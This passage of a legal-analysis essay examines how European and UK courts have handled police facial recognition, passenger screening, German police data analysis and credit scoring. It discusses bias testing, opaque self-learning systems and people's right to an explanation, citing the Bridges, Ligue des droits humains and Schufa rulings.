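The police also had statistics from a constable who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false. About 98 percent of the correct matches and 98.5 percent of the false ones concerned people he classed as white north European. He saw no sign of bias, but he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. About three of the false alerts concerned people outside that group. If such people made up 1.5 percent of the crowds, the software raised false alerts at the same rate for everyone, but if they made up 0.5 percent, it raised them about three times as often for minorities. Nobody could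 find out the true share, because the system had deleted the data to protect privacy. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested" (191).

The remaining issue was the data the manufacturer had used to train the software. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that a system trained on an unbalanced set of faces may make more mistakes with underrepresented groups. To check for this, he said, one would need at least a breakdown of the training data by sex and race. Paul Roberts, who had worked for the manufacturer, NEC, replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. The exact make-up and sources were commercially sensitive, and NEC would not release them. Jain answered that neither he nor the police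 could tell from these assurances whether the software was biased.

The judges refused to choose between the two experts because they thought that choosing was inappropriate in judicial review. They didn't need to, because South Wales Police had never satisfied itself about bias, either directly or through independent verification, and had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit. The company's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but the duty belonged to the police, who could not delegate it (199).

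This is the strongest part of the judgment for anyone worried about opaque systems. It counted a private company's secrecy against the police force that was its customer, whereas in the SyRI case the secrecy was the government's own. That gives every police force a reason to demand tests before it buys. A force may not need the training data for these tests, because an independent laboratory can compare the software's errors across groups, and the judges' reference to independent verification allows for this.

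However, the duty concerns only the process, not the outcome. A force that investigates rigorously, finds some bias and decides to go ahead may have complied with it, because the force decides how much weight to give the finding (175 to 176). A person harmed by the bias would have to bring a separate claim for discrimination.

Bridges won three declarations that the police had acted unlawfully. The court did not prohibit future deployments or order anyone to disclose the training data.

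### A mistaken match at London Bridge

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has used live facial recognition since 2016. On 23 February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone helped to confirm his identity. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

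Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the group's director. Carlo had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the police planned to use the cameras there. The police asked to pause the case while they reviewed their policy, and published a new one on 11 September 2024. In December the two sides agreed to end the original claim, and the police paid Thompson a settlement. So no court ruled on whether the stop was lawful, or on the policy in force when it happened.

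Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with the rewrite, which it says removed broad watchlist categories such as the "associates" of wanted people. The lawsuit may well have influenced the content, and the police conceded that parts of the old text were unclear. But they had decided on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim began, to hold a review.

### Why the new policy passed

The claimants turned their case against the new policy, which permits deployments for three purposes.

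| Purpose | Whom the police may look for | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|
| Policing a hotspot | Suspects in the kinds of crime common there, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and some people under court orders; at missing-person hotspots, missing people | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres |
| Protecting an event or critical infrastructure | Similar groups, plus people with convictions for terrorism and some related offences | Within about 300 metres, or near the closest transport access points |
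| Acting on specific intelligence | Suspects in serious crime, wanted, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime | Where intelligence suggests the person is likely to be |

A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing, after working through essentially the same proportionality questions as a court would.

The claimants argued that the policy still allowed the police to put cameras almost anywhere busy. The High Court held that the breadth of a power does not make it unlawful. The test is whether the rules leave room for arbitrary decisions, those based on an official's "whim, caprice, malice or predilection" (13). The new policy left much less room for them than the one in South Wales, which had hardly any rules on whom the police could look for and none on where.

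Some of the arguments were closer than this contrast suggests. Officers may identify hotspots partly by "operational experience", which the claimants called vague. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch. The claimants also pointed out that a man who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east, and the police accepted that three of the categories had no link to the location. The judges relied instead on the policy as a whole, especially the required assessment of proportionality, which they called an "overarching constraint" (217).

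So an officer's judgement that a deployment is proportionate helped to make the policy lawful, but no judge reviewed any such judgement. The claimants had said that they raised no issue of justification or proportionality (14 to 15), so the court did not decide whether the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition is proportionate.

Another claimant could still ask a court to count the effect on everyone scanned. The Court of Appeal thought a court might do so when the challenge is to a general measure, and a force's whole policy would be one. The facts have also changed a good deal since the Cardiff case. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission counted 1.7 million people scanned in 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, with an average watchlist of more than 15,000.

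### How much of London?

The claimants brought in Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to show how little the policy restrained the police. He tried to calculate how much of the city the hotspot rules covered.

The police divide London into hexagons about 400 metres across. Under the policy, a hexagon can be a hotspot if it is in the top quarter of its local command area for either crime or the rise in crime. Between a quarter and a half of the hexagons can therefore qualify, depending on how much the two rankings overlap. Utley used squares and public data to estimate that hotspots covered 47 percent of the city and that places close enough to count as access routes covered another 38 percent, for a total of 85 percent.

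Lindsey Chiswick, the officer responsible for the technology, objected that this included the Thames and people's back gardens. By her figures, hotspots covered 25 percent of London, and the parts of them where a camera could physically stand covered 7.6 percent of the city. Utley then redid his calculation for roads and paths only and got 62 percent, including access routes. The 7.6 and 62 percent figures seem to measure different things. The police measured usable hotspot space as a share of the whole city, including buildings and rivers, while Utley's figure makes most sense as a share of its streets.

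The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. He had modelled only one part of the policy and left out the other constraints, such as the rules on watchlists. His results followed from the choice of the top quarter, which the claimants had not challenged. The claimants wanted to show that the police could go anywhere crowded, but nobody had asked Utley to model crowds. Most importantly, the judges saw "no inherent link between the area covered by a policy and its lawfulness" (177). They also refused to admit Chiswick's last statement, and compared the exchange to a game of ping pong, but they relied on her earlier evidence that some busy places are not hotspots and some quiet ones are.

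The judges were right on legality, because a rule that allowed cameras on every street in London would still be clear. But the same figures could matter a great deal to fair balance, where a court asks how many people bear the burden and for what benefit. The judges quote Lord Sumption's statement in *Gallagher* that a proportionality test is the only legal tool for deciding how much discretion is too much (59). The claimants had brought a legality claim, although their evidence was suited to a proportionality claim.

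### Clear rules for an unexamined model

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow framing of the London case left significant questions unanswered. One of them concerns race. The claimants suggested that the police might place cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy could fail the test of legality, but found the submissions too "thin" to support such a finding (210). Nobody raised the equality duty that had decided part of the South Wales case. The police had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to study the software's accuracy by race and gender, and a witness described the results as reassuring. Nobody directed the judges to the study's text, and the claimants did not contest the description (137). Neither case, then, contains a finding that the software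 is fair or that it is biased.

A court that reviews only the rules can also make mistakes about the technology. The judges reasoned that adding names to a watchlist causes no more intrusion on innocent people than leaving them off (223). That is true of the scan itself, but every extra picture adds another chance of a mistaken match and so of a false alert. In the laboratory's tests, which the judges had cited earlier, a list of 10,000 produced roughly ten times as many false identifications as a list of 1,000.

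A similar difficulty is that a police force could change the software's threshold without changing its rules on whom to look for and where. The High Court held in 2019 that the law need not specify the software's "sensitivity settings". The Metropolitan Police raised its threshold twice in July 2024. A force could also lower it, and so stop many more innocent people.

Defenders of the English approach can argue that courts decide the claims people bring, and that these claimants chose which claims to bring. They can also argue that judges are poorly placed to test software. A police force can commission a laboratory and a regulator can inspect the results, but a judge with two days of argument can do neither. The equality duty gives the work to those with the expertise and money to do it. This is a good argument about who should do the testing but a weaker one about who should check it, because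 a force may now be able to satisfy a court with a witness's summary of a study that the judges have not read.

The approach also depends on police officers deciding whom the facial recognition software searches for, which allows a written rule to settle the "who" question. Many other systems do not work this way. In a fraud-scoring system, the model picks out the suspects. A rule that officials may investigate "people with a high score" is clear enough, but it does not tell claimants who those people are, because the criteria are inside the model. A court that applied the reasoning in the South Wales case to such a system would soon have to ask what the model looks for.

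### The appeal and the planned law

On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that both claimants said they intended to appeal. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a court granting or refusing permission.

The police are now expanding their use of permanent cameras, which the court declined to consider. The claimants had raised the prospect of such cameras, citing those recently installed in Croydon in south London, and the judges called this speculation about the future (68). SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras in a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. The police planned to put similar cameras on street furniture in the West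 End and Soho by the end of the year.

Parliament may soon replace much of the framework the judges had to work with. For now the police rely on their general common-law powers, data protection law, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and their own policies. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. These would come in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics supports the plan but wants more detail on how the oversight will work. Big Brother Watch also welcomed the promise of legislation but objected that the government had at the same time committed to a fivefold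 increase in the technology.

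## View three: some decisions should be closed to self-learning systems

A court learns little from the rules of use when a model, rather than a police officer, picks out the suspects. On a third view, the state should sometimes not use such a model at all. If nobody can reconstruct why a system flagged a person, she cannot show that the reason was mistaken or unlawful, and neither the official who checks the result nor a judge can correct it. Openness might have saved SyRI, but it wouldn't save a system like this because the state has no explanation to disclose.

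Two courts have moved in this direction. In *Ligue des droits humains* (21 June 2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the law on screening air passengers excludes self-learning systems. Eight months later, Germany's constitutional court held that self-learning can make police data analysis more intrusive, in which case the police need a stronger reason to use it.

### Screening air passengers

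Airlines keep a passenger name record for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, seat, luggage, payment and special meals. A 2016 EU directive requires them to send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit for every flight into or out of the EU. The unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people. It can also apply "pre-determined criteria", which are meant to identify previously unsuspected passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A member of staff must review each match before the unit passes it on.

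The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that implemented the directive. That court referred ten questions to the CJEU.

In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people the software flagged had been flagged wrongly (paragraph 106). This figure combines database matches with hits from the criteria, so it does not measure how the criteria performed on their own.

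The judges still found the system suitable, because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk (123). But they said its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly (124). The court upheld the directive after interpreting it narrowly.

### From opacity to the right to a remedy

One of the judges' two reasons for excluding self-learning systems was the word "pre-determined". It rules out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review" (194).

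The other reason was opacity (195). If no one can understand why a program produced a hit, the staff member's review may become pointless. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, particularly if she wants to argue that the system discriminates.

Suppose a written rule flags a passenger because she paid cash for a one-way ticket an hour before departure. The reviewer knows what to check and may find an innocent explanation. If a large neural network instead gives her a score of 0.93, the reviewer can read the same booking but doesn't know which detail mattered.

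The ruling limits the damage such a hit could do. A unit must not pass on a name unless the human review produces grounds for reasonable suspicion (204). An inexplicable hit should therefore go no further, and the passenger would face only an extra look at her file. But this safeguard does little to help her if the network keeps selecting her because of something that correlates with her ethnic origin. An auditor could discover this by comparing groups of passengers, but the passenger could hardly prove it from her own case. So opacity seriously weakens an individual's challenge, but some forms of control remain possible.

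Commentators disagree about how far the exclusion goes. Rotenberg (2022) wrote that the court had drawn "a red line for machine learning techniques". Kuşkonmaz's *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023) calls the ruling a de facto ban on such systems to the extent that they fail to guarantee an effective remedy. It also discusses the legal scholar Thönnes, who reads the ruling as prohibiting only systems that both adapt without human intervention and are too opaque for a remedy to work. Thönnes worries that authorities will look for "the right AI" to get around the prohibition.

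The cautious reading fits the text better. The judges were interpreting one directive, and they wrote that opacity "might" prevent understanding and "may" deprive people of a remedy. But Article 47 applies wherever EU law does, so the same argument could succeed against other systems.

### The German sliding scale

The German case concerned software that links police databases. Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to it and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, they were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The data included records from a case management system that also covers witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry argued that nobody in that system was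 "uninvolved" as the police use the word.

In its ruling of 16 February 2023, *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in one short paragraph that the analysis was suitable and necessary (53). It decided the case on fair balance, reasoning that the more intrusive the analysis is, the more justification the police need.

How intrusive the analysis is depends mainly on what data the police may include and what methods they may use. Looking up a name in several databases is a relatively mild interference. The interference is more serious if the software searches for statistical patterns without starting from a known fact, and still more serious if it rates how dangerous a particular person is (93 to 98).

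For a serious interference, the police need an "identifiable danger" to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state. An identifiable danger requires specific facts that point to a type of incident, a foreseeable timeframe and particular people (106). For a less serious interference, either the identifiable danger or the particularly weighty interest is enough (107). If the software finds no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, they may only need to respect the purposes for which the data were collected (108).

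Self-learning can make a system's interference with rights more serious. The judges reasoned that such systems refine suspect profiles, or create new ones, in ways that are increasingly hard for people to check (100). They cited the CJEU's passage on opacity but did not impose a general ban. The police may use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the loss of scrutiny. However, a statute that allows analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly rule out self-learning (121). The police might therefore use an opaque system to help find a known group planning an attack, but they could not use one to search their files for future burglars.

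Neither state was using such a system. Hesse's software did not involve artificial intelligence, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, and Hamburg had never applied its law. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not mean self-learning algorithms, but the judges found no real difference between the two words (148). They assessed both laws by what they permitted, not by what the police were doing or intended to do (149).

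This allowed the judges to rule on opaque technology without examining any software, but their judgment therefore contains no finding on how well hessenDATA worked. The court struck down Hamburg's power to analyse data before an identifiable danger arises, and let Hesse keep its equivalent power until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions.

### A model that learns once and then stops

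The term "self-learning" conflates whether a system changes its own criteria with whether anyone can understand them. Engineers often train a model once, freeze its weights and replace it months later with a new version. Such a model has learned from data but does not change while in use.

| System | Changes its criteria without human review | Somebody can reconstruct a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of eight facts, frozen | No | Yes |
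| The same sum, refitted automatically every night | Yes | Yes, if the unit keeps each night's weights |
| Large neural network, frozen | No | No |
| Large neural network that keeps learning | Yes | No |

The CJEU's wording excludes the weighted sum that is refitted every night, even though anyone with the stored weights could work out why it flagged a passenger. It does not clearly exclude the frozen network, whose hits nobody could explain. To this extent the judges did confuse self-modifying rules with unintelligible ones.

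Some commentary suggests that freezing a model would not make it permissible. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, and a frozen network did its learning at that stage. Kuşkonmaz takes pre-determined criteria to mean rules coded by the system's designers, and argues that choosing some features before training does not make the resulting system rule-based.

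Other parts of the judgment support them. The criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances (200), and staff must be able to check that they do not discriminate (206). A unit that cannot say what its network's criteria are would struggle to show either. But the judges wrote "without human intervention or review", which would add nothing if they had meant to exclude every learned model.

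If the remedy is what matters, a court should exclude the frozen network for this purpose and allow the frozen eight-factor sum. The court would then ask whether people can understand a hit, regardless of how the system got its weights.

Unsupervised change is still a separate problem. The version that flagged a passenger in March may no longer exist when her case reaches court in September, and a test from January reveals little about a model that has since changed. Better records and repeated testing would largely solve this. But they would not make a large network readable, so an official who approves each new version would rely on test results without knowing what had changed inside the model.

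The German judges saw part of this difficulty when they warned that even a rigidly programmed system can be too complex for its users or the people affected to scrutinise (101). But a network frozen after training fits neither of the judges' categories, self-learning or rigidly programmed, because it does not evolve on its own and nobody programmed its rules. A statute that bans only "self-learning systems" might still allow one.

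### Is a fixed list any better?

One objection is that written criteria may be cruder than a learned model and so catch more innocent people. The system before the CJEU relied on such criteria and databases, and at least five out of six of its hits were wrong. Suppose software using written criteria flags 600 passengers and reviewers confirm 100. If a learned model found the same 100 by flagging only 300, it would spare 300 innocent people an official's attention. In that case, excluding the model would protect passengers' right to challenge a hit, but more innocent people would be flagged.

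This is a serious objection, but nothing in the judgment shows that such a model existed. Some of the false alerts probably came from errors in the booking data, which the authorities do not verify, and a better model would not correct those errors. Terrorists are also very rare, so a model would have few examples to learn from. If a unit trained it on earlier hits that staff had confirmed, it would partly reproduce the old criteria and the reviewers' habits. The objection is much stronger for benefit fraud, where an agency may have thousands of completed investigations.

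"Pre-determined" criteria can change over time. The CJEU requires units to review them regularly and use experience to reduce false alerts (201). Staff can learn from past mistakes, provided that people decide what to change. A learned model simple enough for people to read might recover some of the accuracy still lost.

If an unreadable model were much more accurate, the two courts' approaches would lead to different results. The CJEU did not weigh accuracy against the loss of a remedy, so better test results would not obviously change its answer. The German scale allows that trade when there is an identifiable danger to life, but not when the police are searching without such a danger. The German approach seems more defensible, since the case for accepting an unexplained result is far stronger when lives are at risk. It still depends on safeguards that the German court did not define, because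 the complainants had not properly raised that issue (48).

### German police law since 2023

Legislatures used the German ruling as a guide when drafting new powers. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation after the ruling, and notes that the judges had asked for improvements rather than rejecting the tool. Hesse amended its law in June 2023. Baden-Württemberg published its new section on automated data analysis in the state's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg (2025), on 2 December 2025.

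The judges had listed many ways to make analysis less intrusive, such as leaving out whole categories of data. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) write that legislatures have made little use of them, which they find hard to understand. Germany's conference of data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz, warned in *Automatisierte Datenanalyse durch Polizeibehörden verfassungskonform gestalten!* (2025) that the methods in use can affect anyone, including victims and witnesses.

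Bäuerle reports that by September 2026, complainants had challenged two of the new laws before the Constitutional Court. The GFF (2025), a civil rights organisation, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025, arguing, among other things, that it lacks legal clarity. Singelnstein, a law professor who represented complainants in the 2023 case, has filed a complaint against Hesse's revised law.

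The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, points out that outsiders cannot see what new links Hesse's software creates between records. Even a search that an officer starts by hand may therefore affect everyone in the combined database. This supports the German judges' warning that software can be opaque even if it does not learn.

The federal government wants similar powers for its own forces. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, criticises drafts for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police for leaving questions about discrimination, human control and effective remedies unanswered. A draft from March 2026 would also let the police test and train software, including self-learning systems. A separate bill in the Bundestag would let prosecutors use automated analysis. So the German ruling has not kept self-learning systems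 out of police work, and lawmakers are now drafting rules to allow some of them.

EU law may set a further limit. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools will regularly count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act permits high-risk systems but imposes extra duties on them. In an opinion on a police bill in Lower Saxony, Pfeffer (2026) adds that national rules implementing EU law must at least partly comply with EU fundamental rights, whose content the CJEU determines. A claimant could then use the CJEU's argument about opacity and remedies against German police software, even though the passenger data directive does not cover that software.

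Authorities may also dispute that the exclusion covers a particular system. Kuşkonmaz reports that three researchers asked EU bodies about the automated risk checks planned for visa-exempt travellers. Only Frontex, the EU's border agency, replied, and it denied that the system was artificial intelligence.

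## View four: explain the result to the person and show the secret to the court

On the fourth view, an organisation may use an unreadable scoring system, but it must explain the result to the person it affects. If the explanation would give away a trade secret, the organisation shows the secret to a judge or regulator, who decides how much of it the person may see. The person can then correct a mistake or contest the result without competitors getting the formula.

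The main cases concern credit scores, which private companies calculate. A credit bureau doesn't have to justify itself under Article 8 of the Convention as a police force does, but the GDPR binds it directly. In these cases, judges have used proportionality mostly to decide how much secret information to reveal, and have said little about whether the score itself is justified.

### What the Schufa ruling settled

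Schufa is Germany's dominant credit bureau. It groups people with similar characteristics and uses each group's past behaviour to predict how likely a person is to pay. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Schufa handles about 320,000 inquiries a day and holds records on 67.9 million people. Its scoring system is learned, since it rests on patterns in past loans, though nothing in the cases suggests that it is a large neural network.

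In 2018 a bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked Schufa what it knew about her. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The second answer could have defeated her claim. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, Schufa did not owe OQ this information, and the bank could not have provided it because it did not know how Schufa had calculated the score.

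The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the Schufa ruling. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (paragraph 73). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low (48). Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it (53, 64).

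The judges did not examine how well the score predicted anything or whether Schufa could have used less data. Whether Schufa was breaking the law depended on whether a German statute authorised its scoring, and they left that question to the administrative court in Wiesbaden (72). But they said that an authorising statute must require appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination (66). A national court that took this passage seriously would have to examine the quality of the model.

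On the same day, the CJEU did weigh competing interests in a companion case about the data Schufa stores. Under German law, the record of a person's discharge from remaining debts after insolvency stays public for six months. The dispute was about credit bureaus that keep their own copies. According to IEU Monitoring, the judges held that after six months the person's rights take precedence over the public's interest in the information, so the bureau must delete it. They left the national court to weigh the interests for the first six months.

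The judges could do this without knowing anything about the scoring model. Anyone can read a storage period, and the German legislature had already decided how long the public needed the record. Nobody had set a comparable benchmark for how many reliable borrowers a credit score may reject. Storage periods can still be contentious. Heise online's *Credit data storage* reports a later case about unpaid bills, in which Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, held that the permitted period depends on where the data came from.

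### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Schufa ruling established who owes an explanation but left open what it must contain. A Vienna court referred that question to the CJEU after a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK gained little from winning. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that the company had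 already done enough, so CK had to sue again.

The information the company had given her was also hard to believe. The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford ten euros a month (27).

The Vienna court did not know what to order the company to disclose, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a list.

| What the expert wanted disclosed | What CK could do with it |
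|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Spot facts that are wrong or should not count |
| The mathematical formula | See how the factors combine |
| The value she received for each factor | Recalculate her own score |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | See how far a fact would have to change to make a difference |
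| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Check that the company really used this rule |

Without the other scores, CK would have to trust that the company had not made up a simple formula for the lawsuit. But those scores are other people's data, which she has no general right to see.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result (57), though it did not adopt the expert's list. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it (56). The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (58), so a general leaflet about credit scoring is not enough. If the company's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, the company must explain the difference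 (65).

A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough (59). The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it (61). For a person scored by a large neural network, that may be the most valuable sentence in the judgment, because it makes the company that chose the model bear the risk that the model is hard to explain.

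The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (62). Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant, Anna, has 570. She lost 40 points for moving twice in the past three years and 35 for opening a credit card in the spring. The credit bureau can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan without the card, with 605 points, or without the moves, with 610. Either explanation helps her if the fact it cites is wrong. But if the bureau mentions only the card, she won't learn that the score penalises people for moving, which matters more to a judge who suspects that it disadvantages people in insecure housing.

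A company can explain a result from almost any model by changing one fact and running the calculation again. This weakens the case for excluding every unreadable network. An air passenger with a risk score of 0.93 might learn that a return ticket would have lowered it to 0.40, and could then show why she had bought a one-way ticket. She would still depend on the operator to choose which fact to vary, and on somebody having tested whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

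### How closed inspection works

Dun & Bradstreet's remaining defence was secrecy. Austrian law excluded access to personal data, as a rule, where access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because EU law requires case-by-case weighing and a state cannot set the result in advance (75).

Under the judges' procedure, a company that thinks the explanation it owes contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (74, 76). It may release all or part of the material to her, but she should not be left with no information at all (72).

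In the SyRI case, a procedure like this would have let the judges check the state's description of its model without showing the secret indicators to anyone else.

The drawback is that the person cannot respond to material she has not seen. A judge who reads in a file that CK moved house twice may have no reason to doubt it, but CK would know at once if one of the addresses belonged to somebody else. EU trade secrets law handles this better in lawsuits over stolen secrets, where courts may restrict access to a small group but must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers (14). The CJEU did not extend this guarantee to requests like CK's, although a national court could come close to it by ordering partial disclosure.

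Closed inspection also leaves judges without the expertise to assess what they are shown. The Vienna court needed an expert just to work out what to ask for, and a judge who received the formula would need one to check it. The company only has to give the court the protected parts of the explanation it owes, which need not include its training data or any record of how often its scores were wrong. A regulator can demand more, because the GDPR gives it access to all the information it needs for its tasks (11).

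### Seven years after a refused loan

OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which decided it on 19 November 2025 in a 137-page judgment. PPC Land gives a detailed account. In July 2018, OQ had applied to borrow 5,000 euros from EasyCredit, a service of TeamBank. Schufa sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, its estimate of the probability that she would pay. That implied that about one in seven similar borrowers would default, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". Schufa had no record of OQ missing a payment, and she had met her mortgage commitments.

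Schufa had calculated the score with a model built specially for EasyCredit, using TeamBank's own experience of defaults. TeamBank argued that the score was only one consideration alongside others such as income and existing debts, but the judges found that the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. It is hard for a lender to argue that a score carries little weight if it had a special model built for one product because the standard score predicted too little.

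The judges held that Schufa must tell OQ which of her data it used and why those data help to predict whether she will pay. It must rank the factors from most to least influential and explain how changes in her data would have altered the score. It must also say whether information about her neighbourhood affected the score, and why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. It may keep the formula, the coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

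The ranking improves on the CJEU's suggestion because the bureau could not choose the more convenient explanation. In Anna's case, it would have to name her moves before the credit card. The order is easy to work out in a weighted sum, but less clear in a model where the effect of one fact depends on several others, because different ways of measuring influence may produce different rankings.

Because OQ had sued the regulator rather than Schufa, the judges required Hesse's data protection commissioner, who had rejected her complaint in 2020, to take action against the company. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that summarised the court's press release, the commissioner may choose which supervisory measure to use. The court also gave permission to appeal, including directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

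By then, more than seven years had passed since the bank's refusal. CK had held a final decision in her favour for more than five years when the CJEU ruled on her case. Few people would go through this for a 5,000-euro loan, let alone a phone contract, and the two cases helped later applicants much more than they helped the women who brought them.

### From more than 250 factors to twelve

In April 2025, while OQ was waiting for her judgment, Schufa announced a different kind of score, which it has been introducing in stages since spring 2026. In lecture slides on the old system, Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria feeding six scores for different industries, with over 100 criteria described as partly hard to explain. The new score has twelve criteria, each with a published number of points that people can add up themselves.

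The Wiesbaden judges used this announcement against Schufa. They saw no plausible reason for it to refuse to explain the old score when it was about to publish the new one in full. This goes a little too far as a general argument, since an old model can still contain knowledge that a competitor would pay for. It is more convincing for OQ's request, which was for a ranking of her own factors, not the formula.

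The lawsuits were probably one of the pressures that led Schufa to simplify its score, but not the only one. Blasek reports that Schufa dates its drive for transparency to 2022, before the CJEU ruled, and traces it to a 2018 report by a consumer advisory council. But the Wiesbaden court had referred OQ's case to the CJEU in October 2021, so the company already knew by then that its secrecy was at risk.

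If a duty to explain leads companies to use simpler models, it may achieve through incentives much of what supporters of the third view want to achieve by prohibition. Schufa's new score resembles the weighted sum of eight facts that anyone with a calculator could check.

### An explanation only after a refusal

Many German courts read the Schufa ruling narrowly. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, held that Article 22 does not protect people from the mere creation of a probability value. Someone who wants to stop the scoring must show concretely that a business based its decision about her at least largely on the score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went further, holding that Article 22 applies only if the automated decision directly takes legal effect, without a third party stepping in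 and taking responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which concerned a case where Schufa produced the score and a bank refused the loan.

Refused customers had to prove what had happened inside a bank whose files they could not see. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how for decades banks referred them to Schufa and Schufa referred them back to the banks.

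On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that people need the proof but made it much easier to provide. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer 2026) describes the main case. In 2023, Schufa sent a man a table of the scores it had given businesses about him over the previous year. For inquiries from the same bank, his supposed probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, without explanation. A court in Dresden ruled that, regardless of whether a score had harmed him, Schufa had to tell him how it weighted the most influential criteria. The Federal Court of Justice set aside this order and those in three parallel cases, and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

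The judges agreed that calculating a score is an automated decision. But they held that a person has a right to an explanation only if a business relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to conclude, perform or end a contract with her. She must prove this, but the court accepted that she can rarely see how a business reached its decision, so she need only show that Schufa sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision followed at about the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless Schufa casts doubt on this. Several higher regional courts, including Munich's, had been stricter.

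The judges largely followed the CJEU on what an explanation must contain. Schufa's letter, which graded types of data from "++" to "–", would not be enough for anyone with a right to an explanation. Schufa would have to state the criteria for the grades and how it weights the types of data against each other. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as why the same man received widely differing scores. A blanket claim of trade secrecy would not excuse it from these duties. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the Dresden court still has to decide how much detail is necessary.

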